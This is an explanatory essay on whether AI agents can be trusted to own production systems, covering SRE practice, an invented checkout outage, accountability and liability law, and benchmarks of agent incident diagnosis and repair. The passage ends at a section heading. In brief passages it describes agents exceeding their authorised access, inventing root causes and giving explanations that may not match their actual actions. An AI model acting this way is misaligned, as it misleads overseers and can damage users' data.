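# Can AI be trusted to own production systems, and what shows that an AI-assisted engineering team is mature?

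## What owning a production system involves

A production system is software that real users depend on, together with its data and the machines it runs on. A bank's payment service is one, but a copy of the same code on a developer's laptop is not, because no customer is affected if it crashes. People have long used scripts to keep production systems running, and AI agents now do part of that work. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by using tools, for example to run commands or change settings. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes an agent at Google called AI Operator that responds first to production alerts and, in minor incidents, applies the fix without waiting for a person.

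Owning a whole service involves more than fixing faults, so whether an AI agent could do it depends on what ownership includes. Most of the vocabulary for describing these duties comes from site reliability engineering (SRE), which Google began over two decades ago to run large services using software engineering methods. A company with five engineers has no SRE department, but someone there has the same duties.

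### How services change and break

Engineers change production software all the time. They write a change, test it and then deploy it, which means putting the new version on the machines that serve users. A cautious team deploys to some of the machines first and watches them before deploying to the rest. This limits the blast radius, which is how much of a system, its data and its users one action can harm. If the new version misbehaves, the team can do a rollback, which returns the system to an earlier version or configuration.

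Change is also the main cause of outages, according to Google's *Implementing SLOs*. Thurgood's *Example Error Budget Policy* (2018) puts its share at roughly 70%, but that document is a template about a fictional game, so the figure is closer to a rule of thumb than a measurement.

Monitoring software watches the service and sends an alert when something looks wrong. *Incident Management Guide* (Crume, Cepoi and colleagues) advises teams to alert mainly on what users experience, such as failed payments, rather than on a system's internal readings, which can be abnormal without affecting anyone. Engineers usually take turns being on-call, which means they must respond to the service's alerts at any hour. According to Google's *Being On-Call*, they typically have five minutes to respond for a service that users face directly and 30 minutes for a less urgent one. An engineer on Google's network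 infrastructure recalled having only three minutes after an alert to get to a computer and start fixing the problem.

### An outage at a shop's checkout

In this invented example, an online shop's checkout receives 100 orders a minute, day and night. At 14:00 on a Tuesday, the team deploys a new version, which adds discount vouchers, to 40% of the checkout's servers. At 14:10, those servers start rejecting every order. This is an incident, an event that degrades a service or threatens to. At 14:13, an alert reaches the on-call engineer, who is on the team that owns the checkout and acts with the team's authority. She is at her desk by 14:16.

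Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* advises engineers in a major outage to make the system work as well as it can before looking for the cause, much as a pilot in trouble flies the plane before investigating the fault. So the engineer resists her instinct to look for the bug and first assesses the damage to decide whether the checkout should stay open. If the rejected orders fail cleanly, with an error page and no money taken, she should leave it open, because six customers in ten can still buy. If the faulty servers charge the card and then lose the order, she should close it, because every extra minute leaves another 40 people out of pocket. Google's *Embracing Risk* makes a similar distinction between missing profile pictures, which are a nuisance to fix quickly, and an application that shows one user's private contacts to another, which may have to be taken down entirely. The engineer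 compares a handful of failed orders with the payment company's records, finds no charges and leaves the checkout open. She also asks a colleague to warn customer support and put a notice on the website.

Next she diagnoses the problem. She asks what changed last, because working systems tend to keep working until something acts on them. The voucher release went out ten minutes before the trouble. The payment company might also be at fault, but a payment fault would affect the old and new versions alike, and only the servers with the new version are failing. Their logs show that they have run out of database connections, and it looks as though each voucher check opens a connection and never closes it.

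That leak is the probable root cause, the fault from which the incident's symptoms follow. Engineers often can't establish more than a probable cause. Google's troubleshooting chapter gives two reasons: several factors may cause a failure only in combination, and reproducing it on a live system may mean more downtime. Sometimes no single component has failed. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) opens a chapter on such outages with a day in 2019 when people searching Google Maps for places in Japan mostly could not find them. The owner has to decide how much certainty is enough to act on. Here she has enough, since a rollback will do little harm if she is wrong.

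She could instead send all the traffic to the healthy servers, but six machines would then carry the load of ten. She could restart the faulty ones, which would free their connections and silence the alert, but orders would start failing again ten minutes later. A repair is an action that restores the service and lasts, so a restart isn't one. A rollback is, but it disables the vouchers the shop emailed to customers that morning, which she accepts. If the release had also contained an urgent security patch, the choice would have been harder, because rolling back would have removed the patch too. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect this problem to grow as AI speeds up the writing of code and dozens of changes pile up behind each faulty one. They favour switching off only the faulty feature or deploying a small targeted fix.

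She starts the rollback at 14:30, and the errors stop at 14:34. The fault took ten minutes to appear the first time, so five minutes without errors is little evidence of recovery. She watches until 15:00, places a test order and looks for orders stuck halfway. AI Operator also waits for a set period after a remedy, and finishes if the alert clears. With a five-minute wait, it would have accepted a restart of the checkout as a fix, so somebody has to decide what counts as recovered and how long the system must stay that way.

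The last stage is prevention. Engineers hold a review, called a postmortem, to establish what happened and what to change. Google's *Postmortem Culture* lists common triggers, including data loss and a rollback by the on-call engineer, and says the review must identify contributing causes without blaming anyone. In this shop, the review produces three proposals: test new versions under an hour of realistic load, alert when a server is about to run out of connections, and halt a deployment automatically when the new version fails more often than the old one. All three take time away from new features, so the owner must decide which ones the team will do and when. The outage lasted 24 minutes, but Google estimates that an incident takes six hours of work on average, including diagnosis, repair, the write-up and bug fixes.

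### How much failure the owner permits

Whether 24 minutes was a bad day or a catastrophe depends on a number that the owner chose beforehand. A service level objective (SLO) is a stated target for reliability, such as 99.9% availability over 30 days. The error budget is the unreliability that the SLO permits, or 100% minus the target. Thirty days contain 30 × 24 × 60 = 43,200 minutes, so the allowances are:

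- at 99.9%, 43,200 × 0.001 = 43.2 minutes of complete outage, the monthly figure in Google's *Availability Table*;
- at 99.99%, 43,200 × 0.0001 = 4.32 minutes.

Partial outages are easier to handle by counting requests. The invented checkout receives 4,320,000 orders in 30 days, and a 99.9% target lets 4,320 of them fail. During the incident, 40 orders failed per minute for 24 minutes, for a total of 960, or 22% of that budget. Thurgood's policy requires a postmortem for any incident that uses more than 20% of a four-week budget, with at least one top-priority task to address the root cause. Apart from that, the shop carries on. If it had promised 99.99%, the budget would have been 432 failures, and the same incident would have used more than twice that. The policy would then require the shop to halt all changes except top-priority fixes and security patches until the service was back within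 its target.

The stricter target is also hard for people to meet. If every order had failed, the 4.32 minutes of permitted downtime would have run out before the engineer reached her desk at 14:16, and before the end of the five minutes that Google typically allows on-call engineers to respond. This is probably the clearest argument for putting software on call, since a person who has to be paged can't respond fast enough to meet some targets.

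A target of 100% availability is impractical. Parts fail even in systems with spares, and users reach the service through phones and networks that fail more often than it does. A team that had to preserve a perfect record could also never change anything. Each further "nine" of availability costs more and adds less. In Google's example, a service has revenue of $1 million and every request is worth the same. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% adds 0.09 percentage points of availability, worth $900, so the improvement isn't worth making if it costs more than that. This calculation leaves out customers who lose patience and don't come back, and weighing that loss takes business judgment. Google therefore wants the SLO to belong to someone with the power to trade new features against reliability, perhaps the chief technology officer in a small company. The error budget also works only if the people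 defending it have the authority to stop a launch.

### Writing, operating and owning

Whoever wrote the voucher code had more or less finished when the change passed its tests and was released. The engineer on call operated the checkout by watching it, diagnosing the problem and restoring it. Ownership is ongoing responsibility for a service, both during and between incidents. It includes deciding on changes, keeping the service running, repairing it and answering for the result.

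Much of the work of owning a production system happens when nothing is wrong. The owner chooses an availability target of 99.9% over 99.99%. She tells the marketing department that vouchers will wait a week for a load test, or decides that a week's sales are worth the risk of launching without one. She also has the power to refuse to keep supporting a service. Google's reliability engineers have a drastic form of this power, which they call "give back the pager". If a service breaks too often, they can require its developers to take all the on-call duty until it meets their standards. Google says this happens rarely, because the two sides can almost always improve the service together.

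Papapanagiotou and colleagues grade agents on a scale that runs from L0, where people investigate and act by hand, to L4. At L2, the agent can carry out a change once a person has approved it. At L3, it acts alone in well-defined scenarios. At L4, it would manage an entire incident, trying another remedy if the first one failed, until the service was stable again. AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. The scale measures only how an agent operates a system. It doesn't cover choosing the SLO, judging whether a feature is worth its risk, or explaining to customers why an afternoon of orders was lost, so an agent could reach L4 without owning the system.

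Osmani (2026), in *Own the Outer Loop*, the written version of a conference talk, draws a similar line for building software. Agents investigate, implement and verify, while an engineer looks at the evidence and decides whether to ship, block, narrow or reject the work. His reason is that agents "cannot inherit the consequences". This argument is about who answers for a decision, and it doesn't show that an agent would decide badly. An agent might well choose a more sensible SLO than an overworked product manager would.

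### What "trust" would have to cover

Asking whether an AI can be trusted with the checkout therefore combines several questions that can have different answers. One is whether the AI can do the work. If it is given the alert and the right access, and it finds the leaking connections and rolls back even once, that is enough to show that it can.

An agent that owns a production system has to do the work reliably, and how reliably depends on the SLO and the blast radius. One success is little evidence of reliability. If an agent handles 95% of incidents correctly and the team has two incidents a month, it will get roughly one a year wrong. That is a very good result if the agent merely gives up and wakes an engineer, but one failure a year is far too many if the agent deletes the order records. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that agents act so fast, and on so many machines at once, that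 their mistakes can spread further than a human operator's.

Owning a production system also involves being accountable when it fails, which means having to explain the outcome and bear its consequences. Theories differ on whether an AI could ever be accountable in this sense. A good record doesn't settle the question, and deciding who is accountable doesn't make an agent more competent. For example, a supplier could sign a contract to pay for every lost order even if its agent managed databases badly.

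Whether the surrounding team is ready is a separate question. The invented shop deployed to four servers in ten and had a rollback that worked. If the same agent worked in a shop that deployed to every server at once and hadn't tried a rollback for a year, the same voucher bug would stop all the orders, perhaps until evening. Readiness can also fade after the handover. Google's on-call chapter warns that engineers who spend too long away from production lose touch with it and discover the gaps in their knowledge only during an incident, so it recommends that each engineer be on call at least once or twice a quarter. Papapanagiotou and colleagues, also writing about Google, argue that preserving manual skills artificially is counterproductive when the work no longer scales, and that engineers should design the limits on agents instead. The older advice to keep engineers on call looks safer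 for now, because AI Operator hands an incident to a person whenever it can't find the root cause, and those incidents need the most practice.

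## Who can be held to account when an AI runs the system

Suppose the online shop puts an agent in charge of its checkout, and the agent writes and deploys the voucher release that loses 960 orders. Customers want an apology, the chief executive wants an explanation, and somebody has to absorb the lost sales. It seems fair to make someone explain an outcome and bear its consequences only if they also had the authority to act and some control over what happened. A human owner, or at least the firm they work for, usually has the authority and control, and can explain the outcome and bear its consequences, so there is little reason to treat these four things separately. An agent can have some of them without the others.

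### What an agent has and what it lacks

A firm can give an agent authority much as it would a new employee, by stating what the agent may do and giving it the necessary access. AI Operator, Google's incident agent, already has authority to fix minor incidents alone. But an agent's access can exceed its authority. If the checkout agent's password also opens the order database, the agent can delete the orders even though nobody has authorised it to.

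Control is harder to judge. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), lists three things a person needs before others can fairly hold them responsible: knowledge of the facts surrounding the action, the ability to decide freely, and other actions to choose from. An agent that reads the checkout's logs and rolls back instead of restarting has the facts and the alternatives, at least in a practical sense. Philosophers dispute whether even people decide freely, but Matthias leaves that dispute aside because the practical problem of assigning responsibility remains either way. In the few minutes before a person wakes up, the agent has more control over the checkout than anyone in the company.

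An agent can also write an explanation in seconds, but it may not match the process that led to the faulty command. A log of the commands and the data the agent had read is better evidence. Osmani points out that agents now work for hours at a time and leave some of their decisions unrecorded, which makes reconstructing what happened very laborious. Being able to explain an outage is also different from having a duty to explain it. The chief executive can dismiss an engineer who lies about an outage, but she has no comparable power over an agent, and the vendor may have replaced the model by the time she asks.

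The agent falls shortest on consequences, because it has no money to compensate anyone and no job to lose. A commenter on Andy Masley's blog concedes that nobody can punish a current AI in a way that hurts it, but argues that this doesn't matter because the whole purpose of accountability is to change bad behaviour, which training already does to AI. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks accountability requires suffering, since courts fine companies, which feel nothing either. But retraining the model wouldn't pay for the lost orders, and the shop only rents the model. It can rewrite the agent's instructions, remove its permissions or cancel the contract, but only the vendor can change the model itself. So even by the commenter's definition, somebody has to be able to put pressure on the vendor.

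### The case for keeping a person accountable

The best-known statement of this case is a page supposedly from a 1979 internal IBM training course, which reads "A computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. Its origin is uncertain. Willison (2025) reports in *A computer can never be held accountable* that an image of the page seems to have first appeared online in 2017, that its owner says a flood destroyed the original in 2019, and that IBM's archivist searched several times without finding a copy.

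The conclusion on that page doesn't follow from its premise. If a computer can't be accountable, a person has to be, but that person needn't make every decision. If the shop adopted its postmortem's proposal to halt failing deployments automatically, software would override a decision to launch, and whoever chose the rule could still be held accountable for it.

Osmani argues more carefully that a person should decide whether to ship. He says that someone must be able to explain what changed, why it was safe, and what will happen if that judgement was wrong. He suggests that every codebase carry an "accountability contract" recording what people understood when they accepted a change, what evidence they used and who was accountable. People would set the constraints, review a sample of the output and audit the records, but they wouldn't have to watch each step the agent takes.

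In practice, the accountable person may not understand the system well enough to answer for it. Osmani himself cites a randomised trial by the AI developer Anthropic, in which engineers who used AI scored 50% on a comprehension quiz about their code, against 67% for those who didn't. He also cites a Wharton study in which nearly three-quarters of people accepted the AI's answer when it was wrong. Neither study was about running a live service, but they suggest that an engineer can sincerely approve a change without being able to explain it, in which case her signature would do little more than record who is accountable.

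A different reply is that firms already answer for the machines and contractors they use. If a delivery company loses a parcel, the customer complains to the shop, and the shop tries to recover the cost from the delivery company. Similarly, if the shop's AI agent caused an outage, the shop could apologise and compensate its customers, then recover part of the cost from the agent's vendor under their contract and the rest from an insurer. This arrangement would not require an engineer to approve the agent's changes.

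This shows that one party can do the work while another answers for it, but not that the loss will fall on a party that can prevent the next one. A delivery company that loses parcels also loses customers, so it has a reason to take care. An agent has no such reason, so the vendor that trains it or the shop that sets its permissions needs one. If the contract leaves the shop with the whole loss, the vendor may notice the failure only when the shop cancels. An insurer that raises the premium after each outage gives the shop a reason to tighten the agent's permissions, but the insurer can't explain why the orders failed.

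Using several agents makes it harder to recover the cost of a failure from vendors. IBM's *Autonomy without accountability*, written by consultants who sell this kind of automation, gives the example of a retailer during a big sale. The cloud infrastructure adds capacity, the security systems tighten their controls and the monitoring tools start repairs. Each does what its designers intended, yet the site slows down and costs jump. If every vendor delivered what it promised, the retailer may have nobody to claim against, and it has to answer for the result because it chose to combine the tools. The paper similarly concludes that a company's leaders remain accountable even when software acts at machine speed.

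### When nobody had enough control

Matthias thinks it would sometimes be unjust to hold any of these parties responsible. He starts from how people ordinarily assign blame for machines. If someone burns down their house while using a candle normally, they are responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the user couldn't have expected it. In both cases, somebody was able to control what the device would do.

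When a machine learns while in use, there may be nobody with enough control over its actions to take responsibility for them fairly. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap. He imagines an adaptive lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had adjusted its own program to the traffic in the building, and neither could the people running the building.

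In his view, better statistics don't close this gap, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their optimum doesn't rule out a particular error. Adding a human supervisor often fails too. The machine may have information the supervisor lacks, or may handle too many variables too quickly for anyone to follow, as with a group of 16 lifts in a 90-floor building.

The checkout agent differs from the lift in that its model usually stays the same between the vendor's updates. Its behaviour still depends on the logs, documents and messages it reads while working, none of which the vendor has seen. Suppose the agent deploys 30 changes overnight and one starts failing at 03:00. The on-call engineer was asleep, hadn't seen the change and couldn't have predicted the fault. By Matthias's standard, it would be unjust to blame her for it. It would be fair to judge what she did after the alert woke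 her, given what she could see by then.

But the gap is probably narrower than Matthias suggests. He assumes that society needs learning machines because simpler ones can't handle tasks such as traffic control and automated medical diagnosis. A shop doesn't need an agent to run its checkout, so whoever handed the checkout over made a choice. They could foresee that there would be faults, even if they couldn't foresee the particular fault that occurred, and they could have limited the damage, for example by releasing each new version to only a tenth of the servers. Matthias allows something similar in a footnote, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly advertising the dangers. Some faults will still happen even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Matthias notes that societies already use insurance and taxes to spread the cost of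 accidents that were nobody's fault, and they could do the same for an agent's unforeseeable mistakes.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

People rarely accept that an accident was nobody's fault. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied how blame falls on a human operator who had little control over an automated system. In a moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

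One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, and newspapers blamed the accident on human error. But the control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water in a crucial tank. The operators had to infer its level from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

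Elish finds the same pattern in the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent much of their careers monitoring automation rather than flying by hand. One of them pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could officially have failed. Elish accepts that they made mistakes and that automation has made flying much safer overall, but she objects that "human error" generally means the operator's error and leaves out the designers'.

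Operators aren't always blamed when a system fails. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses, and press reports blamed the computer. The technicians couldn't see that anything had gone wrong, and by the time the accidents became public, months of investigation had already implicated the manufacturer. Elish infers that moral crumple zones tend to form immediately after a highly publicised accident. Judging by her cases, another warning sign is an operator who can see that the system is failing but lacks the information or authority to correct it.

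The on-call engineer at 03:00 is in much the same position. She knows from the alert that the checkout is failing, but she hasn't read the change that broke it, and the outage will be public by morning. Because her name is on the rota, the easiest explanation is that she took too long to roll back. Google's practice of blameless postmortems would help her inside the company, but customers and journalists don't have to follow it.

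Requiring her to approve every change could make things worse. If the agent submits 120 changes in an eight-hour shift, she has four minutes for each, if she does nothing else. She would take on the blame for all 120 without gaining much control over any of them. The human decision Osmani wants would then become a moral crumple zone. He sees part of this danger and argues for checks that slow agents to a pace at which people can verify the work. Her approval would also mean little if the marketing department could overrule her when she said no.

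Amazon's account of a recent incident leaves some doubt about where the blame belongs. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* describes several serious outages on Amazon's retail site in one week of March 2026, including one that blocked checkout for six hours. Internal documents referred to a "trend of incidents" tied to AI-assisted changes. Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that it happened because an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company then added reviews by senior engineers.

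By Amazon's account, the engineer could have checked the agent's advice, so this isn't a clear case of a "moral crumple zone", where a person is blamed for a failure they had little control over. But somebody also let the wiki go out of date, and somebody gave an agent access to it. If the investigation had stopped at the engineer, the same wiki could have misled another engineer.

### What law and contracts assign today

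European financial firms have the clearest rules. Under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a bank or insurer that buys technology services must "remain fully responsible" for its legal obligations at all times. The Act defines these as digital and data services that a supplier provides on an ongoing basis. That seems broad enough to include a hosted agent, so a bank can't shift responsibility for its obligations to the agent's vendor.

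The Act also puts ultimate responsibility for technology risk on the firm's management body, roughly its board, whose members must know enough to assess that risk. Regulators can summon the firm's representatives to explain what happened and, subject to national law, can penalise board members and other individuals responsible for a breach. An engineer could be one of those individuals, but the regulator has to consider how responsible the person was. These rules move accountability up towards the people who chose to use the agent, which works against moral crumple zones.

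The contract with the vendor must specify service levels and require the vendor to help with incidents, free or at a price agreed beforehand. For critical functions, the firm must also have the right to inspect and audit the vendor, and a tested plan for leaving it without disrupting customers. A bank would struggle to meet that last requirement if its engineers had forgotten how to run payments without the agent.

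The invented shop isn't a financial firm, so none of this binds it, but a broader law is about to change. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date from 9 December, which some legal guides still give. According to Product Law Perspective (2026), products released earlier stay under the old rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones. Vendors update agents often, so an agent released this autumn may not stay under the old rules for long.

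The directive counts software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If defective software harms someone, its manufacturer has to compensate them even if it took reasonable care. This avoids much of Matthias's problem, because the injured person doesn't have to show that anyone could have predicted the mistake. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume one that the claimant has shown to be likely, and the manufacturer then has to rebut that presumption. Some of the gap remains, because a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time couldn't have revealed the defect.

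The directive would still do little for the shop. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. If the agent deleted the shop's order records, the shop couldn't use the directive to recover its loss. A customer whose order merely failed would have no claim under it either, though they might have one under their contract with the shop.

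A family that lost its photographs because an agent wiped a storage service would have a better case, and no contract could take away their right to compensation for a defect. They would still have to persuade a court that the software was defective, meaning it didn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect. It's unclear whether one bad decision by an agent would be enough, and no court has ruled on that because the directive doesn't apply yet.

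Whether the shop or its vendor bears the loss depends mostly on their contract. Suppose the shop pays $2,000 a month and the contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees, or $24,000. If the average order is worth $50, the 960 failed orders come to $48,000 in sales, so the vendor would owe at most half. It might owe nothing if the contract doesn't treat an agent's mistake as a breach. If the agent destroyed a full day's orders, worth $7.2 million, the cap would cover a third of one percent. The shop should compare the cap with the most damage the agent could do, and buy insurance for the difference or give the agent less access.

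### Whether an AI could itself be accountable

An AI could in principle be held accountable. The law already lets companies own property, sign contracts and pay damages, even though companies have no feelings. A legislature could give an AI a similar status, with a fund to pay claims. But somebody would have to put money into the fund, and somebody would have to be able to change the AI after it lost a case, so its accountability would still depend on people and firms.

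For now, "accountable AI" can only be shorthand for an arrangement among people and firms. Under the two European laws, an agent is a product or part of a service, and companies and individuals answer for it. The shorthand is harmless if the arrangement is good. Before handing over the checkout, the shop should decide who may switch the agent off at 03:00, who will explain the outage to customers in the morning, and whose budget pays for it. If the on-call engineer has to explain the outage but needs a manager's permission to switch the agent off, the shop has created a moral crumple zone, however good the agent is.

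## Diagnosing and repairing a single incident

Researchers can measure how well an agent handles one incident by deliberately breaking a copy of a service and telling the agent to restore it. They call this method fault injection. To recreate the voucher outage, they would set up a copy of the checkout, run a program that places fake orders, and add code that opens database connections and never closes them. Unlike engineers in a real outage, they would know the root cause in advance, and they could reset the copy to the same starting point for the next agent.

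In some tests, the agent reads alerts, logs and measurements saved from the broken copy and names the root cause. In live tests, the agent works on the running copy and can change it. Most tests of both kinds use Kubernetes, software that runs an application's many parts across a group of machines.

Naming a root cause is much easier to score than a repair. If the researchers broke the voucher code, a short program can check whether the agent named it. When the task is only to diagnose, every agent reads the same files and can't change them. Scoring a repair is harder because several different repairs can work. The shop's engineer could have rolled back, switched off the vouchers or deployed a small fix, and a fair grader would accept all three but reject a restart, because the errors would return. To tell whether a repair worked, the grader has to keep sending orders for a while and check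 that the agent hasn't deleted anything. Live tests are also slow and expensive. For *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) set up a fresh copy of a whole application for each of 3,000 attempts.

An injected fault may leave little trace in the data, so the answer key for a diagnosis test still needs care. For *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (Cai, Nie and colleagues, 2026), three reliability engineers separately confirmed the evidence for each of 400 cases. The benchmark's key records what an expert should see in the data, which can differ from what the injection command did. In 62.5% of the cases, the evidence came from at least two kinds of data, such as logs and performance measurements, so an agent that read only the logs would often miss part of it.

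How researchers inject a fault also matters. Many use "chaos engineering" tools, which interfere with an application from outside, for example by slowing its network. Clark, Su and colleagues argue in *SREGym* that an engineer can end the resulting symptoms only by stopping the tool. They prefer to create the underlying fault, for example by deleting a setting that a service needs, so that the agent can repair it as an engineer would.

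### Naming the root cause

Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) contains 59 recorded Kubernetes incidents. In one, users can't reach the front end of a demonstration shop. The alerts show when the problem began, the logs narrow it down to traffic entering the front end, and the configuration files contain a network rule that blocks all the front end's ports. An AI agent searches these files with typed commands and submits a list of the components that caused the incident, which here should contain only that rule.

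An agent that misses any root cause scores zero for that attempt. Otherwise, its score is the share of its listed components that are root causes, so naming the rule and one service that wasn't at fault earns 50%. When the test launched in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with an average of 47%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 46% and Qwen3.7 Max with 42%. Listing extra components lowers the score even when an agent finds every root cause, so Claude may have found them all in more than 47% of its attempts. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since then, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now.

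Longer investigations didn't produce better answers. GPT-5.5 took an average of 31 turns per incident, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 and scored only 30%. Artificial Analysis and IBM found that models that kept investigating tended to add symptoms, or the fault-injection software itself, to their lists of causes. Naming the software is partly an artifact of the test, because it did cause the incidents but wouldn't be present in an ordinary outage.

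An agent can also name the right root cause for poor reasons. Fu and colleagues cite Cloud-OpsBench, a set of 754 recorded Kubernetes tasks, where root-cause accuracy was 0.76 but the "evidence-closure" rate, which reflects whether the evidence supported the diagnosis, was only 0.38. If all the well-supported diagnoses were correct, about half of the correct ones lacked support. They also cite ORCA-bench, where the weakest model invented an implausible root cause in 40% of its reports.

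*Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined how agents reach their diagnoses, using 5,000 attempts by nine agent designs, nearly all running on a Qwen model. The researchers mapped how each fault had spread from one service to the next. The agents were better at listing the affected services than at working out which had affected which, even when they had named the right source. In one failed attempt, the agent reached the faulty service but didn't look at its measurements, then went back and blamed the service showing the symptom. When the researchers added a check of the agent's reasoning against the evidence, accuracy rose by between 3.5 and 35.1 percentage points, depending on the agent and the test. Teams can therefore reduce some of this weakness by changing how they set agents up, without waiting for a better model.

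An agent's reasoning matters even when its answer is right. A person who has to approve the agent's repair at 03:00 can only judge it by the evidence, and a team that misunderstands how a fault spread may prevent the wrong thing afterwards. A lucky diagnosis is also weak evidence of how the agent will do on the next incident. A probable cause can still be enough to restore service, as it was when the shop's engineer rolled back and customers could buy again.

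Unlike most of these tests, ORCA-bench includes tasks with no fault. In 195 of its 1,079 tasks, the right answer is that nothing is wrong. Alerts in production are sometimes false, and an agent that always finds a fault might "repair" a healthy checkout. Neither SREGym nor Incident-Arena includes such cases, so their scores don't show how often an agent would leave a healthy system alone.

### Choosing what to do about it

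Once an agent knows the root cause, it has to choose a remedy. Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, tested this step with 302 incidents on Online Boutique, a small demonstration shop. The agent reads the recorded evidence, names the faulty service and the type of fault, and then picks a target and an operation to apply to it, such as a restart or a higher memory limit. The grader compares this plan with a list of valid plans for that incident.

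The strongest results came from Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax, DeepSeek and GLM models with software that looked up relevant material for them. They named the faulty service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents, but only 36.8% to 60.3% of their plans were valid. Even when a model correctly identified both the service and the type of fault, 39.5% to 62.0% of its plans were invalid.

Success depended heavily on the type of fault. When a service ran short of processing power, all five models chose the correct, routine remedy every time, which was to run more copies of the service. They all scored zero when the fault lay in DNS, the system that turns a service's name into a network address. Restarting an affected service, such as the shopping cart, doesn't fix this kind of fault if it leaves the broken DNS rule in place.

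A score of zero for five models is suspicious, though. Qi and colleagues explain that the plans often left out which connection to repair. The grader requires this detail, but a human colleague could perhaps have filled it in. DNS faults made up 96 of the 302 incidents. Without them, GLM's share of valid plans would rise from 60% to 88%, and Qwen's from 48% to 71%. The researchers also wrote a fixed rule that turned a diagnosis into a plan. Given the correct diagnosis every time, it produced valid plans for only 59.9% of incidents. They infer that knowing the service and the type of fault isn't enough to choose a repair, but a strict answer key would have produced the same result.

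The researchers then carried out Qwen's plans on a running copy of the shop, and all 146 valid plans restored it. They counted a recovery only if the plan was also on the valid list, so the test doesn't show how many of the other 156 plans would have worked. The study gives good evidence that diagnosis and repair are separate skills, and weaker evidence about how large the gap between them is.

### Repairing a running system

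A live test avoids this problem because the grader can check what happened to the system. Clark and colleagues built 90 of these tests, in which the agent submits a diagnosis and then attempts a repair. In one, the front end of an online shop has lost the setting it uses to find the shopping cart, and an unrelated service has a suspiciously low memory limit. The agent Stratus noticed the memory limit, raised it and never checked the missing setting. Another agent, Codex, traced the failing cart requests back to the front end, put the setting back and restored service.

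An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grades each diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent named the component where the fault began rather than one it affected. Its verdict matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. Sonnet is still a slightly awkward judge, because two of the four agents also run on it. Ordinary programs grade the repairs by checking that the fault is gone and that users' requests succeed again.

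The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded. The figures in brackets are for attempts in which the researchers also caused brief, unrelated disturbances like those that occur in real systems.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Repaired | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% (62.6%) | 75.6% (76.3%) | 60.7% (53.7%) |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% (51.5%) | 78.5% (65.5%) | 54.8% (40.2%) |
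| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% (59.3%) | 65.2% (64.0%) | 53.3% (45.9%) |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 41.3% (38.9%) | 60.6% (57.3%) | 32.9% (30.4%) |

Stratus, which several of the same researchers had built earlier, had the best repair rate. They attribute this to its ability to undo a failed fix and try another. The disturbances reduced every agent's rate of correct diagnosis, because agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the fault. The effect on repair rates varied more, with a drop of 13 percentage points for Stratus with Sonnet and none for Claude Code.

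Agents often repaired systems they had misdiagnosed. They succeeded 35% to 59% of the time after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 69% to 88% after a correct one. Some recognised a familiar symptom and applied the usual remedy. Others saw that the failure continued, dropped their first theory and tried again. Neither approach is necessarily bad, because restoring service comes first. But trial and error on a live checkout is safe only if failed attempts do no harm, and a program that checks whether the system has recovered may not detect harm elsewhere.

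The agents did much worse on less familiar failures. On 34 problems taken from earlier tests, Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired 60.8% in the quiet condition. On 13 problems of new kinds, it did both for 28.2%, and Stratus with Sonnet fell from 63.7% to 17.9%. In one of the new problems, a disk occasionally failed to read data. Stratus and Claude Code each tried it three times, blamed the application's code every time, and never suggested examining the disk. In another new kind of problem, a brief surge of traffic makes services retry their requests so often that the retries keep the system overloaded after the surge has passed. The agents usually found one of the two interacting causes, but none found both.

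Thirteen problems are too few to give a precise rate, and GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 are no longer the newest models, but the pattern is still a warning for anyone planning a handover. The shop would probably start by giving an agent its most common incidents, and a good record on those would be weak evidence that it could handle a failure it hadn't seen before.

### Checking that a repair lasts

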